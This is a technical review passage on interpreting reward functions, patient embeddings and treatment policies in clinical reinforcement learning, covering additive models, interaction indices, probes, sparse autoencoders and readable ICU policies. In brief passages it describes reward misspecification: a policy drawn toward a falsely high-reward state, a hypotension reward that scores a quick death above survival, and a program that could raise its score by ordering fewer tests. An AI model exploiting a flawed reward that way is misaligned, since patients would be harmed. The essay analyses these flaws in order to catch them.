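In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of pattern in ordinary laboratory values. They fitted additive models to three versions of MIMIC and to the pneumonia data. In MIMIC-IV, the risk of death was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that, although higher creatinine means worse kidney function. Continuous dialysis use jumped at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. Patients with a sodium level above 155 mEq/L had a lower risk than patients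 at 145, near the top of the healthy range, and doctors gave more water and electrolytes once the level passed 150.

Lengerich and colleagues interpret these dips as effects of treatment. The timing supports that interpretation, but the data are observational and can't prove it. They warn that a program might target such a region and try to keep creatinine high. A reward for lowering predicted risk would encourage this, because it could give credit when a patient's creatinine rose from 4 to 7.

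The creatinine curve hides an interaction because it mixes patients who are on dialysis with patients who are not, as Zhu and colleagues' severity score does. A blood pressure curve would likewise mix different patients if the model had no information about vasopressors, because some patients at 65 mmHg need none and others are on the maximum dose.

### Additive models with a few pairs

Since most of the possible interactions may not matter, one can build a model that includes only a few of them. Caruana and colleagues use the form

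$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

where $g$ converts a probability into log-odds and $P$ is a short list of pairs. The single-feature terms are curves, as before, and each pair is a heat map. The program fits the curves first, then searches what they leave unexplained for the strongest pairs. Cross-validation decides how many to keep.

For 14,199 pneumonia patients with 46 features, the model kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. One pairs age with cancer. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, as expected, but among those with cancer it is highest in the youngest. Caruana and colleagues suspect that childhood and adult cancers account for the difference. A heat map of the pair shows this pattern clearly, which separate curves for age and cancer could not do.

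The model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but this time the effect was visible on a graph, and a doctor can delete the term or redraw it. The graphs also revealed two suspicious effects that the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to protect patients. Deleting the asthma term removes its false benefit, but the records still don't show how high the risk would be for patients with asthma who stayed at home, so an expert has to supply that number. Other features that go with asthma may still carry part of the same false benefit.

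Reading a pair takes more effort than reading a curve. For the patient at 65 mmHg on a high dose, a doctor has to add the values from the pressure curve, the dose curve and the heat map. The curves also depend on which patients are in the data. In the toy reward, the pressure curve drops by 1 if healthy patients are the reference and by 2 if the curve averages over equal numbers of patients with normal and high lactate. *BAM* (2026) argues that pair functions can have shapes so complex that the whole model becomes hard to understand, and it restricts each function to an ellipse.

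A model's size also makes it hard to interpret. Caruana and colleagues' model for hospital readmission had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, which implies that it included about 500 of the nearly 8 million possible pairs. They call the model intelligible and demonstrate this with the six largest terms for each of three patients. Those terms explain the three predictions readably, but nobody will inspect all 4,456 graphs to find another rule like the one about asthma.

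### How much accuracy the readable form costs

In the pneumonia data, the additive model did better than the opaque ones. Recent clinical studies mostly find that additive models do slightly worse. Şakiroğlu and Çolak (*Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) set the number of feature pairs to 10 and predicted which of 387,407 emergency visits would end in admission. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, 2026) used additive curves with 28 features to predict intensive care deaths in MIMIC-IV and at a university hospital in Dresden.

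| Prediction task (AUC) | Logistic regression | Additive model | Opaque boosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths, Caruana and colleagues | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Readmission, Caruana and colleagues | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Emergency admission, Şakiroğlu and Çolak | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.821 |
| Intensive care deaths in MIMIC-IV, Bohlen and colleagues | – | 0.876 | 0.885 |
| Intensive care deaths in Dresden, Bohlen and colleagues | – | 0.893 | 0.897 |

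The additive model never trails by more than 0.01. Most of its advantage over logistic regression comes from fitting curves instead of straight lines. In Caruana and colleagues' study, the curves raised the AUC by 0.011 for pneumonia and 0.027 for readmission, while adding pairwise interactions raised it by less than 0.004 in each case. Dividing the measurements into ranges chosen by medical experts slightly lowered the pneumonia AUC, by about 0.01.

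Sometimes even nonlinear effects add little to prediction. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* (2026) found no statistical difference between a regularised logistic regression and a random forest.

The ranking changed when Bohlen and colleagues trained each model in one hospital and tested it in the other. For predicting deaths, the additive model was now the best in both directions, and the boosted trees and neural networks lost more accuracy than the simpler models. The curves also showed some of the differences between the hospitals. A lower fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air went with a higher risk of death in MIMIC-IV but a lower risk in Dresden, probably because the two hospitals record patients without a ventilator differently. Such reversals in the curves did not fully explain why the complex models lost more accuracy.

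Researchers often attribute a model's better performance to interactions without testing for them. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model to Predict Mortality* (2026), on sepsis patients with a clotting disorder, suggests that boosted trees outperformed scores such as SOFA because they may capture combinations such as old age with slow lactate clearance. But SOFA also has coarse steps and weights that were not fitted to these patients, which could also explain the gap. Comparing the trees with an additive model that uses the same inputs would isolate the effect of interactions, and the table above suggests that the additive model would close much of the gap.

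Predicting outcomes well with ten feature pairs does not show that ten pairs can explain a reward network. Deaths and admissions are noisy, so a model can miss a real interaction without losing much accuracy. A reward network's output has no such noise, and an explanation has to match it for the individual patient. AUC is also calculated across all patients, so a model could misjudge every patient at 65 mmHg on a high dose and still have a high AUC if there are few of them.

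A few pairs of features should be enough when the strong interactions each involve two named features and enough patients have each combination. The $p\times d$ reward can be fully explained with one pair, while an additive model would do no better than chance, however many curves it used. A model limited to pairs cannot represent a rule that needs three features at once.

When a reward function scores treatments, the pairs a doctor most needs to see are those that combine a dose with a measurement. If the reward is the sum of one part for the patient's condition and one for the dose, the dose with the highest immediate reward is the same for every patient, and any tailoring has to come from later steps. With 48 measurements and two drugs, there are 1,225 possible pairs, of which 96 combine a dose with a measurement and one combines the two drugs. A doctor could review these 97 pairs in a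 long afternoon.

Choosing the pairs from data is less reliable. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, tested how much the choice depends on sample size. When the standard method used 400 samples instead of 500, it picked only about 60% of the same eight interactions. Their method, which finds interactions by querying a large pretrained model, repeated 75%. These were small, general datasets with fewer than ten features, while a hospital record has far more features and far more correlation between them. Two equally accurate models could give a doctor different lists of what interacts with blood pressure.

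### Scores for the interactions themselves

*Interaction indices* extend Shapley values to groups of features, so they can explain a network's joint effects without changing the network. For the patient with low pressure and high lactate, they can assign a penalty of 1 to each problem and an extra 2 for having both. This is the toy reward's rule, which the equal shares of 2 did not show. For the $p\times d$ reward, with the average patient as reference, they assign zero to each feature alone and everything to the pair.

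According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), a version of the Shapley value that includes groups of features of every size reproduces the model's output exactly. With 27 inputs that could mean 134 million numbers, so in practice analysts have to limit the group size, and different indices then give different results. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the conditions that determine a unique Shapley value for each feature don't determine a unique value for each group. The values from some earlier indices don't add up to the output, and another index puts too much weight on the largest groups allowed.

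Suppose low pressure, high lactate and a high vasopressor dose cost nothing unless all three are present, in which case they cost 6. Limited to pairs, three published indices describe that patient as follows:

| Index | Effect of each feature | Effect of each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | −2 | −3 | −15 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Faith-Shap | +1 | −3 | −6 |

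Low pressure by itself appears harmful, neutral or beneficial, depending on the formula. Each index is correct by its own definition, but a doctor who saw only the single-feature column would draw a different conclusion about the same reward from each one. The indices also require evaluating the network on altered records, so they have the same problem with impossible patients.

### Forcing a curve to go one way

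A designer can rule out some interactions instead of describing them all. A *monotonicity constraint* forces the output to move in only one direction as a feature increases, for example so that a higher creatinine never raises the reward when everything else stays the same. Interactions can still change the size of the effect from patient to patient, but not its direction. A doctor can therefore rely on a statement like "at the same blood pressure, a higher vasopressor dose never counts as a better condition" without examining the network.

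Such a constraint would have blocked the asthma rule and the falling creatinine curve, but it would not have recovered the true risk. Suppose three equally large groups with creatinine levels of 2, 4 and 7 mg/dL have death rates of 20%, 30% and 20%, and the last rate is low because of dialysis. The least-squares fit that never falls has values of 20%, 25% and 25%. The estimate at 7 looks more plausible, but it may still be far below the risk without dialysis, and the estimate at 4 has become less accurate.

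Many measurements are also healthiest in a middle range, so a curve that only rises or only falls doesn't fit them. Lengerich and colleagues use this fact to separate normal risk curves from suspicious ones. A dip in the middle of the curve usually marks a healthy range, while a peak there suggests that treatment has lowered the risk at the far end. A designer could apply the same idea to a reward by requiring it to increase as blood pressure rises to the normal range and decrease as blood pressure rises beyond it.

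### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for using readable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere could replace it. If it doesn't match everywhere, it is wrong for some patients, and usually nobody knows which. Şakiroğlu and Çolak similarly argue that explanations added afterwards are second approximations, which can become inconsistent when features are correlated. The small losses in the table above strengthen the case for readable models.

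One reasonable objection to readable models is that they still lose some accuracy, even if the loss is small. In both hospitals studied by Bohlen and colleagues, opaque models predicted deaths better when there was enough local data. In Jia and colleagues' comparison of six models on regression tasks, an additive model with four selected interactions ranked ahead of boosted trees on average but behind the large pretrained network. Readable models also need named inputs, which a scan or a doctor's free-text note doesn't supply. And when a model has thousands of terms, a person can read each one but will struggle to understand the model as a whole.

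A readable model doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people shown a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following the model when that would have helped, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

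The argument for a readable form is stronger for rewards than for predictions. A predictor that is slightly wrong about a rare kind of patient makes only a few errors. But training a policy maximizes its reward, so if a rare combination of features has a mistakenly high reward, the policy can learn to choose actions that lead to it. An explanation that holds for 90% of recorded states offers little protection if training steers the policy toward the other 10%.

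A designer can also combine the two approaches by training an opaque reward network, fitting a readable reward to it, and training the policy on the readable one. Jia and colleagues do something similar for prediction, using the large network only to find the interactions and then fitting an additive model. A mismatch between the two rewards can still make the policy worse, but it can't make the explanation false, because the doctor reads the same formula that trained the policy.

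## What can be read from a deep patient representation

A doctor can understand a reward formula only if its inputs have clinical meaning. If the inputs are the coordinates of an embedding, the short vector that a network computes to summarise a patient, a doctor can't relate even a three-term formula to blood pressure or kidney function. The same is true of a policy that chooses doses from an embedding. Researchers therefore look for clinical quantities in the embedding, but finding one is much easier than showing that the reward formula or policy uses it.

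### Why the coordinates have no names

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and the first happens to rise with kidney failure and the second with liver failure. A patient is at (3, 1), and the reward deducts 2 for every unit of the first coordinate, which makes 6. Now rotate the whole embedding by 45 degrees. The patient moves to (1.41, 2.83), and a reward that deducts 1.41 for every unit of either coordinate again deducts 6. The two versions agree for every patient, because for any rotation $Q$

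$$w\cdot z=(Qw)\cdot(Qz)$$

where $z$ is the embedding and $w$ holds the weights that the next step applies to it. After the rotation, each coordinate mixes kidneys and liver. Training depends only on the output, so it doesn't favour the version with clinical names. Some networks apply a function to each coordinate separately, which does favour certain orientations, but not necessarily clinical ones. On the ball-shaped severity map, too, a rotation leaves every patient's distance from the centre unchanged.

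The dimensions of a patient representation can lack clinical names even when no deep network is involved. In *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) learned a treatment policy for multiple sclerosis from the records of 5,700 patients in two American health systems. They compressed 893 clinical variables into 24 principal components, which are the weighted sums that capture the most variation between patients. This step is linear, so anyone with the software could print the 893 weights behind each component. No doctor could use that printout, even though it would be a perfectly faithful explanation of the component.

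The components may also change with the sample. The study repeated its analysis on 50 random splits of the patients and computed new components each time. A different sample can flip a component's sign or mix it with another component that captures a similar amount of variation, so component 7 in one split may not mean the same thing as component 7 in another.

The reward in this study is easy to read because it is 1 minus an eighth of a disability score that runs from 0 to 8. Only the state is hard to interpret, and non-linearity makes it harder. Xu, Xia and colleagues also give the policy the square of each component, and a single square contains 398,278 products of two different variables. A deep network doesn't even have a fixed weight for each measurement, because the effect of each measurement changes from patient to patient.

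### Probes

A probe gets around the missing names by asking whether a named quantity can be recovered from all the coordinates together. The researcher collects the embeddings of many patients whose lactate is known, fits a small model to some of them, usually a linear one,

$$\hat y=u\cdot z+b,$$

and measures how well it predicts lactate in the others. The result is a score such as the share of variance explained. Rotating the embedding doesn't matter, because the fitted weights $u$ rotate with it.

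A high probe score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Lactate is often one of the network's inputs, and even an untrained network with random weights can preserve much of the information in its inputs. A powerful probe can also compute a quantity that the embedding contains only in a complex form. Researchers should therefore keep the probe simple and fit the same probe to the raw measurements and to an untrained network's embeddings.

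In *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) offer the broadest comparison of embeddings for sepsis treatment. They trained seven kinds of encoder, the part of a network that produces the embedding, on 19,418 patients from MIMIC-III. Each encoder learned to predict the next values of 33 vital signs and laboratory results, using embeddings of 4 to 256 numbers. They then compared the embeddings with three severity scores, SOFA, SAPS II and OASIS.

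Killian and colleagues reported the average correlation between the embedding and each score, without fitting a probe. With ordinary training, it lay between −0.01 and 0.01 for all seven encoders and all three scores. They concluded that these embeddings fail to encode information correlated with the scores.

That conclusion is hard to believe. The 33 measurements include one for each of SOFA's six organ systems, among them creatinine, bilirubin and platelets, and the better encoders predicted roughly half of the variation in the next set of measurements. They could hardly have done that if they had discarded everything related to SOFA. A likelier explanation is that positive and negative correlations cancelled out. The article doesn't specify how it calculates the average, but suppose it averages over the coordinates. Let one coordinate be SOFA plus $x$, and another be $x$ minus SOFA, where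 $x$ is uncorrelated with SOFA and has the same variance. Their correlations with SOFA are +0.71 and −0.71, which average to zero, yet a linear probe could recover SOFA exactly by taking half the difference between the two coordinates.

Killian and colleagues also trained versions in which the loss fell as these correlations rose, and the averages increased to between 0.31 and 0.67. This shows only that the training worked, since it targeted the correlations directly. The increase had no demonstrated benefit, so an embedding can evidently correlate more strongly with clinical scores without being more useful. Predictions of the next measurements became slightly worse for most encoders and clearly worse for two, and the treatment policies didn't improve. The encoder that led to the best policy in off-policy evaluation had the weakest correlation with SOFA of all seven, even in the versions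 trained to increase it.

### Information that is present but unused

Even a perfect probe leaves open whether the rest of the network does anything with the quantity. A network with two coordinates is enough to show why. Let $m$ be a patient's blood pressure and $l$ the lactate, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The embedding and the reward are

$$z_1=m+l,\qquad z_2=m-l,\qquad R=\tfrac12(z_1+z_2)$$

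| Patient | Pressure | Lactate | Embedding | Probe for lactate, ½(z₁ − z₂) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | (3, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 2 | (1, −3) | 2 | −1 |

The probe recovers lactate exactly for every patient, but the lactate terms cancel in the reward, which equals the blood pressure. Patients A and B have the same reward despite very different lactate values.

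Several common checks would miss that the reward formula ignores lactate. Inspecting the weights would suggest that lactate counts, because both coordinates vary with lactate and both have a weight of ½. Correlations would suggest the same, because in real records patients with low pressure also tend to have high lactate. If the correlation between pressure and lactate is −0.6, the correlation between the reward and lactate is also −0.6.

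Intervening on the embedding correctly shows that the reward uses pressure and not lactate. Lowering the lactate stored in patient A's embedding by 2, with pressure held fixed, moves the embedding from (3, −1) to (1, 1) and leaves the reward at 1. Lowering the pressure by 2 instead, from the same starting point, moves the embedding to (1, −3) and drops the reward to −1.

In a real network, a researcher has to repeat the embedding edit for many patients, because lactate might matter only when blood pressure is low. The edit also has to be repeated for every output, because the same embedding can feed a reward that ignores lactate and a policy that depends on it. A researcher could also change the lactate in the patient's record and run the whole network again. This tests the entire path from record to output, whereas editing the embedding tests only the later steps. As with Shapley values,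 either edit can describe a patient who could not exist.

### Concept directions

Doctors often think in concepts broader than a single measurement, such as "infection" or "damage from a drug". *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) adapted a method from image recognition that tests whether a network uses such concepts. The method starts from a trained network and two groups of patients, one that fits the concept and one that does not.

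1. Run both groups through the network and save their embeddings.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the groups. The direction $v$ at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the patients with the concept, is the concept direction.
3. Calculate how fast the output changes as the embedding moves in that direction:

$$S=\nabla h(z)\cdot v$$

Here $h$ is the rest of the network, from the embedding to the output, and its gradient $\nabla h$ measures how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. In the two-coordinate example, the gradient is (0.5, 0.5), so the sensitivity is 0 along the lactate direction (0.71, −0.71) and 0.71 along the pressure direction (0.71, 0.71).

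Mincu and colleagues distinguish three findings. The network *encodes* a concept if the classifier performs better than chance, the concept is *present* in a patient if the patient's embedding moves in the concept's direction over time, and it *influences* the output if the output's sensitivity to it differs from zero. They first checked the method on artificial data with two concepts and two labels, where each concept determined only one of the labels. The network encoded both concepts, but its prediction of the second label was sensitive only to the second concept, so the method correctly showed that the first concept was encoded but not used for that label.

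They then applied it to a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from 70,770 features of MIMIC-III records.

| Concept | Groups compared | Encoded? | Influence on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Patients who developed it and patients who didn't | Yes, with high accuracy | Always positive |
| NSAIDs (painkillers that can harm the kidneys) | Kidney injury with and without an NSAID beforehand | Yes, less accurately | Small and unclear |
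| Antibiotics, as a sign of infection | Kidney injury with and without antibiotics beforehand | Yes, 61–65% accuracy | Some |
| Sex | Women and men who developed kidney injury | Not detectably | Not established |

The kidney injury result was a deliberate sanity check, since the network had been trained to predict that event. The antibiotics result would be more informative, but the classifier put more than a third of cases in the wrong group, and because the groups were of equal size, guessing would have misplaced only half. A direction can pass a significance test and still be a poor indicator of infection. Mincu and colleagues similarly warn that the NSAID result could mean either that the network hardly uses the concept or that the direction misrepresents it.

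A negative result is also hard to interpret. Sex wasn't among the network's inputs, and no classifier could detect it in the embedding, but Mincu and colleagues don't rule out that the network relies on it. Their groups may have been too varied, or the time window may have missed the relevant changes.

A direction can also reflect quantities other than the intended one. Suppose a researcher in the two-coordinate example skips the classifier and draws the direction from a typical low-lactate patient to a typical high-lactate one. With the correlation of −0.6, these patients have lactate values of −1 and +1 but also pressures of +0.6 and −0.6. Moving from the first to the second lowers the reward by 1.2 entirely because of the pressure, but the researcher would wrongly report that high lactate lowers the reward. A classifier fitted to plenty of exact lactate values would avoid this error. But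 patients who were prescribed a drug usually differ from those who weren't in many other ways too. Mincu and colleagues matched their groups on age, length of stay and several other factors, and they acknowledge that a missed factor could still produce a convincing direction. They also warn that users may adjust the groups until they find the concept they expect.

An average sensitivity can also hide an influence, as average effects did for the reward that depended on matching the vasopressor to the blood pressure. Researchers should therefore report sensitivities by patient group, or at least report their spread.

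### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept directions can find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts from the embeddings alone and splits each one into a few parts taken from a long list of possible features. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied one to a network that reads a hospital record as a sequence of events and predicts the next event. It turns an embedding $h$ of 384 numbers into 3,072 features, keeps only the 16 largest and rebuilds the embedding from those:

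$$f=\mathrm{TopK}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights until $\hat h$ is close to $h$. Only 16 features can be nonzero at each point in a record, so it helps if each one stands for something specific. Sparsity also limits rotation of the features, because a rotation would make most of the 3,056 zeros nonzero.

The features still have to be named, and Sainsbury and colleagues named them after the events that activated them most. Near the input, almost half of the features responded to a single kind of event, but in a deeper layer the average feature responded to about 30 kinds. They call one of these deeper features, the strongest single predictor of death, "elevated troponin with leukocytosis", meaning signs of heart damage together with a high white blood cell count. High troponin accounted for only 30% of its activations, so the name leaves out much of what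 activates the feature. They don't describe testing the names with clinicians. A simple test would be to give doctors a name and a set of new records and ask them to pick out the records that activate the feature.

Most of the features also depended on the autoencoder's random starting point. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained it from three such points, only 21% of the features in the deeper layer recurred, even though two features counted as matching if their directions were within about 46 degrees of each other. They advise against treating individual features as reliable markers.

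The decomposition can lose information. This loss was measured by fitting the same simple model separately to the original embedding, the sparse features and plain counts of the recorded events. Each fitted model predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of records.

| Input to the prediction (AUROC) | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.914 | 0.880 |
| Sparse features | 0.836 | 0.871 |
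| Counts of events | 0.864 | 0.827 |

In MIMIC-IV, a doctor who wanted something readable would have done better with the counts. When the records covered the whole stay, the ranking changed and the sparse features reached 0.997. But those records include events such as comfort-care orders, which show that doctors already expect the patient to die.

Sainsbury and colleagues also tried the kind of intervention that separates present from used information. The network can generate possible futures for a patient, and in these, patients on the blood thinner warfarin tend to have a higher INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. If certain features carry that link, deleting them should weaken it. Replacing the whole embedding with the rebuilt version would add errors of its own, so they applied only the change:

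$$h'=h+W_d(f'-f)$$

where $f'$ is the feature list after the deletion. This made the measurement noise about 86 times smaller. In three of four experiments, changing the features for high INR had a larger effect than changing randomly chosen features did on average. But none of the effects fell outside the range that the random features produced, so the experiments don't show that the network relies on these particular features. It may store INR in many places at once.

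Deletions had clearer effects in *Beyond Label Attention* (2024), which studies a language model that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to medical text. Removing features strongly affected the model's performance even when the features came from a first set of autoencoders, which the researchers considered badly trained and later replaced. Those autoencoders were trained on data that included the filler used to pad short texts, and many of their features had no medical relevance. Only about 500 features accounted for many of the effects. A strong effect on the output therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder's features are generally clinically meaningful.

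In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) had a language model name the features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from medical image embeddings. Ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the original embedding's performance on downstream tasks. They also searched for images using written descriptions, which is a useful check on the names because a wrong name should bring up the wrong images.

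### Encoders built around a model of the circulation

A designer can fix the meaning of some coordinates in advance instead of searching for names afterwards. Nanayakkara and colleagues did this in the sepsis system that later supplied the states for their severity-map experiments. The encoder takes the patient's characteristics, past vital signs, organ scores and treatments, and must output quantities from a model of the circulation, such as the volume of blood per heartbeat and the resistance of the arteries. Fixed equations then rebuild the measurements from these quantities, whereas an ordinary autoencoder would use a second network. The equations treat the arteries as an electrical circuit with one resistance and one capacitance. Training can therefore succeed only if the coordinates behave like the quantities in those equations.

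The equations reproduced heart rate and blood pressure closely. The mean squared error was 6 per time step with complete data, 59 when a quarter of the data was corrupted and 258 when half was. If these figures are averages over the outputs, the typical errors are about 2, 8 and 16 mmHg or beats per minute.

A representation can reconstruct the records accurately even when some of its coordinates have the wrong values. In a simple model of the circulation, mean blood pressure is the cardiac output (the blood pumped per minute) times the resistance. An output of 5 litres per minute with a resistance of 16 gives a pressure of 80 mmHg, and so does an output of 4 with a resistance of 20. But the first patient has wider arteries and a stronger flow than the second, so a doctor might treat them differently. The records constrain the product much better than its factors, just as clinicians' decisions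 constrain a reward's policy better than its weights. Nanayakkara and colleagues work with such products and describe output times resistance as an unidentifiable state. One could validate the separate factors against cardiac output measured by ultrasound or a catheter.

The products can still make a policy easier to understand. The trained policies recommended vasopressors more often as blood pressure and the product of stroke volume and resistance fell, which fits the purpose of these drugs. To see which inputs mattered, Nanayakkara and colleagues shuffled each one and measured how much the estimated returns changed. Shuffling is an intervention, so it tests what the network uses, but shuffling one input at a time can create combinations of values that no real patient could have. The most important inputs included the circulation quantities and several unnamed coordinates of a separate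 embedding of the laboratory results.

### New signs of illness or traces of hospital routine

An unnamed feature may still be meaningful, because a network might detect a pattern that predicts illness but that doctors haven't described. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in 41,628 patients who had abdominal CT scans. They trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of the scans, the radiologists' reports and the laboratory results, which gave 4,285 features. They tested each feature against 141 diagnoses made one to four years later. After a strict correction for the 604,185 comparisons, 397 features predicted at least one diagnosis.

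Many of these features are familiar. One labelled as liver cirrhosis with enlarged veins, for instance, predicted liver cancer in all four groups of patients. But radiologists had not consistently documented nearly half of the high-risk features found in the scans. Some of those may be new signs of disease. Others may be findings that radiologists recognise but leave out because they are irrelevant to the reason for the scan. A gap in the reports therefore justifies looking at the images again but is not evidence of a discovery.

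Other features clearly came from care already given. Holland and colleagues found features for tubes, drains and the aftermath of surgery. One feature in the study by Sainsbury and colleagues responds to a benzodiazepine, an opioid and propofol, the usual sedatives for a patient on a ventilator. When Mincu and colleagues removed inputs one at a time from their kidney network, the presence of an entry for a patient-warming device had the largest effect.

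Replication in other hospitals is the most common test of an unnamed feature. Holland and colleagues found 4,463 links between features and diagnoses, of which 69.3% replicated in further patients from the original site and 74.3% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 54.7% of the links from scans and reports replicated. This is good evidence that the patterns aren't accidents of one sample. It doesn't show that the same features would reappear after retraining, because the same trained autoencoders produced them at every site, and a new one might split the embeddings differently. It also doesn't rule out that a feature reflects hospital routine, since hospitals share many routines. For example, a sedation feature would predict death almost anywhere that doctors sedate ventilated patients.

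Comparing hospitals with different treatment habits is a harder test. If one hospital warms only its sickest patients and another warms everyone after surgery, a feature that reflects the warming device should predict death much better at the first hospital. Adjusting for recorded treatments and general illness also helps, though it can't remove the influence of unrecorded factors. After Holland and colleagues made this adjustment, only one imaging feature and three laboratory features kept broad links across groups of diseases, although other features remained linked to particular diseases.

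Timing can also help to separate the two explanations. Suppose a feature predicts death and is most active in patients whose lactate is measured every two hours. A researcher could compare patients tested that often because a study protocol required it with patients tested that often because a doctor was worried. If the feature predicts death only in the second group, it reflects the doctor's concern. If it predicts death equally well in the protocol group, and does so before any change in treatment, it is more likely to be a sign of illness. The strongest confirmation would be physical. Doctors who don't know the outcomes could learn to recognise the sign in new patients, or an independent measurement such as a biopsy could show what it corresponds to.

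A feature that reflects how often doctors order tests can still contain clinical information. A doctor may order more tests after seeing mottled skin or confusion that nobody entered in the record, so the feature may be a good predictor. Using it in a reward function would cause trouble, because a program that also orders tests could raise its score by ordering fewer.

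## What clinicians can do with these explanations

Clinicians could use explanations to catch a wrong goal, notice that the program has misread a patient, or decide whether to follow its advice, and each use requires an explanation of something different. A doctor who learned that a reward depends on how often patients have blood tests, for example, could object to that goal before anyone trained a policy on it.

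| What the clinician wants to do | What needs explaining | Example of a useful finding |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a wrong goal | The reward | A steady lactate of 9 mmol/L costs nothing |
| Catch a misread patient | The state | The program can't tell dialysis from recovering kidneys |
| Decide whether to follow advice | The policy and the evidence behind it | Very few similar patients ever received this dose |

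Clinicians can catch a wrong goal even when they can't read the policy. *DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a deep network to set calories, protein and water for tube-fed patients. The network is opaque, but its reward is a formula based on survival and on target ranges for glucose, phosphate and sodium. Before rescaling, the formula gives 1 point for glucose at 140 mg/dL, the middle of its range, and 0 at either end, 100 or 180. A doctor reading the formula can ask why 100, which is close to a normal fasting level, scores no higher than 180.

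Much of the research aimed at clinicians explains the policy instead, which helps with the advice but can leave the goal unexamined.

### Nineteen decision points for low blood pressure

A policy is easier to read if it covers only the situations in which doctors disagree. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for such situations in 15,653 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. They considered four options: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both.

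The program first learns which measurements make two patients similar for predicting treatment. It then selects hours with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for which at least two of the four treatment options had each been given to 20 or more close neighbours. Clustering these hours produced 19 *decision regions*. The policy chooses an option in each region and follows usual practice everywhere else, so the whole policy fits on one chart.

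The chart is the policy itself, so its fidelity isn't in doubt, and clinicians can dispute individual entries. In region 6, for example, the policy tends to recommend both fluids and vasopressors. But these patients have already received a lot of fluid and need high levels of oxygen, so clinicians may worry that any additional fluid would enter the lungs.

The records couldn't settle such disagreements. Zhang and colleagues read the clinical notes of 50 patients whose doctors had chosen a different treatment from the policy's. They found general plans, such as reducing vasopressors as tolerated, but no reasons for specific treatments.

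### A readable policy with a doubtful goal

Regions 17 and 18 contain the patients with the most severe low blood pressure. Zhang and colleagues trained three policies with different rewards, and two of them, including the one with a reward based on blood pressure, recommend no treatment in these regions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may be so ill that treatment makes little difference. A doctor who read only the chart might think it sensible to regard treatment as futile.

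The reward formula suggests a more troubling explanation. In the version based on blood pressure, entering a region costs between 0 and 1, with the highest cost for the lowest pressure. Death costs 1 and survival costs nothing. Take two invented patients who both start in region 18:

| Course | Rewards | Total before discounting |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment, dies | −1 | −1.0 |
| Treated, passes through two more regions, survives | −0.9, −0.6, 0 | −1.5 |

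The patient who dies gets the better score because death ends the penalties. The reward for the other policy that withholds treatment has a similar flaw. It deducts the observed death rate for the patient's region and treatment at every visit but nothing more when the patient dies, so a long illness that ends in survival can score lower than a quick death.

The third reward gives 1 for survival and 0 for death, so it can't favour a death in this way. Zhang and colleagues don't name the policy trained on it among those that withhold treatment in regions 17 and 18. This is consistent with the rewards causing that advice, but confounding could produce the same advice, for instance if the treated patients were sicker in ways that the records don't show. One could test this by making the penalty for death larger than any total penalty a survivor could accumulate, then retraining. If the retrained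 policy recommended treatment, the old reward would be the likely cause.

Off-policy evaluation gave no warning. The two policies scored −0.44 and −0.48, both better than the −0.67 for current practice.

### Shallow trees and imitation

Researchers can also make a policy readable by *distillation*, which means fitting a surrogate model to it. In a 2025 workshop paper, *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles trained deep networks on MIMIC-III sepsis records and distilled them into shallow decision trees with a fidelity of at least 0.998.

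A fidelity score needs a baseline. If a policy chooses the same action in 99% of states, a tree with no splits that always chooses that action has a fidelity of 0.99. The tree also copies whatever the policy learned from its reward. If Zhang and colleagues' policy had been a deep network, a tree that matched it perfectly would have reproduced its advice for region 18 without showing where that advice came from.

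Lan and colleagues also trained networks to both maximize the reward and imitate clinicians. Agreement with clinicians rose from 0.231 to 0.906, and the policy's estimated value didn't fall. The estimated value is therefore no reason to prefer the policy trained without imitation. A tree distilled from the policy trained with imitation would mostly describe what clinicians already do.

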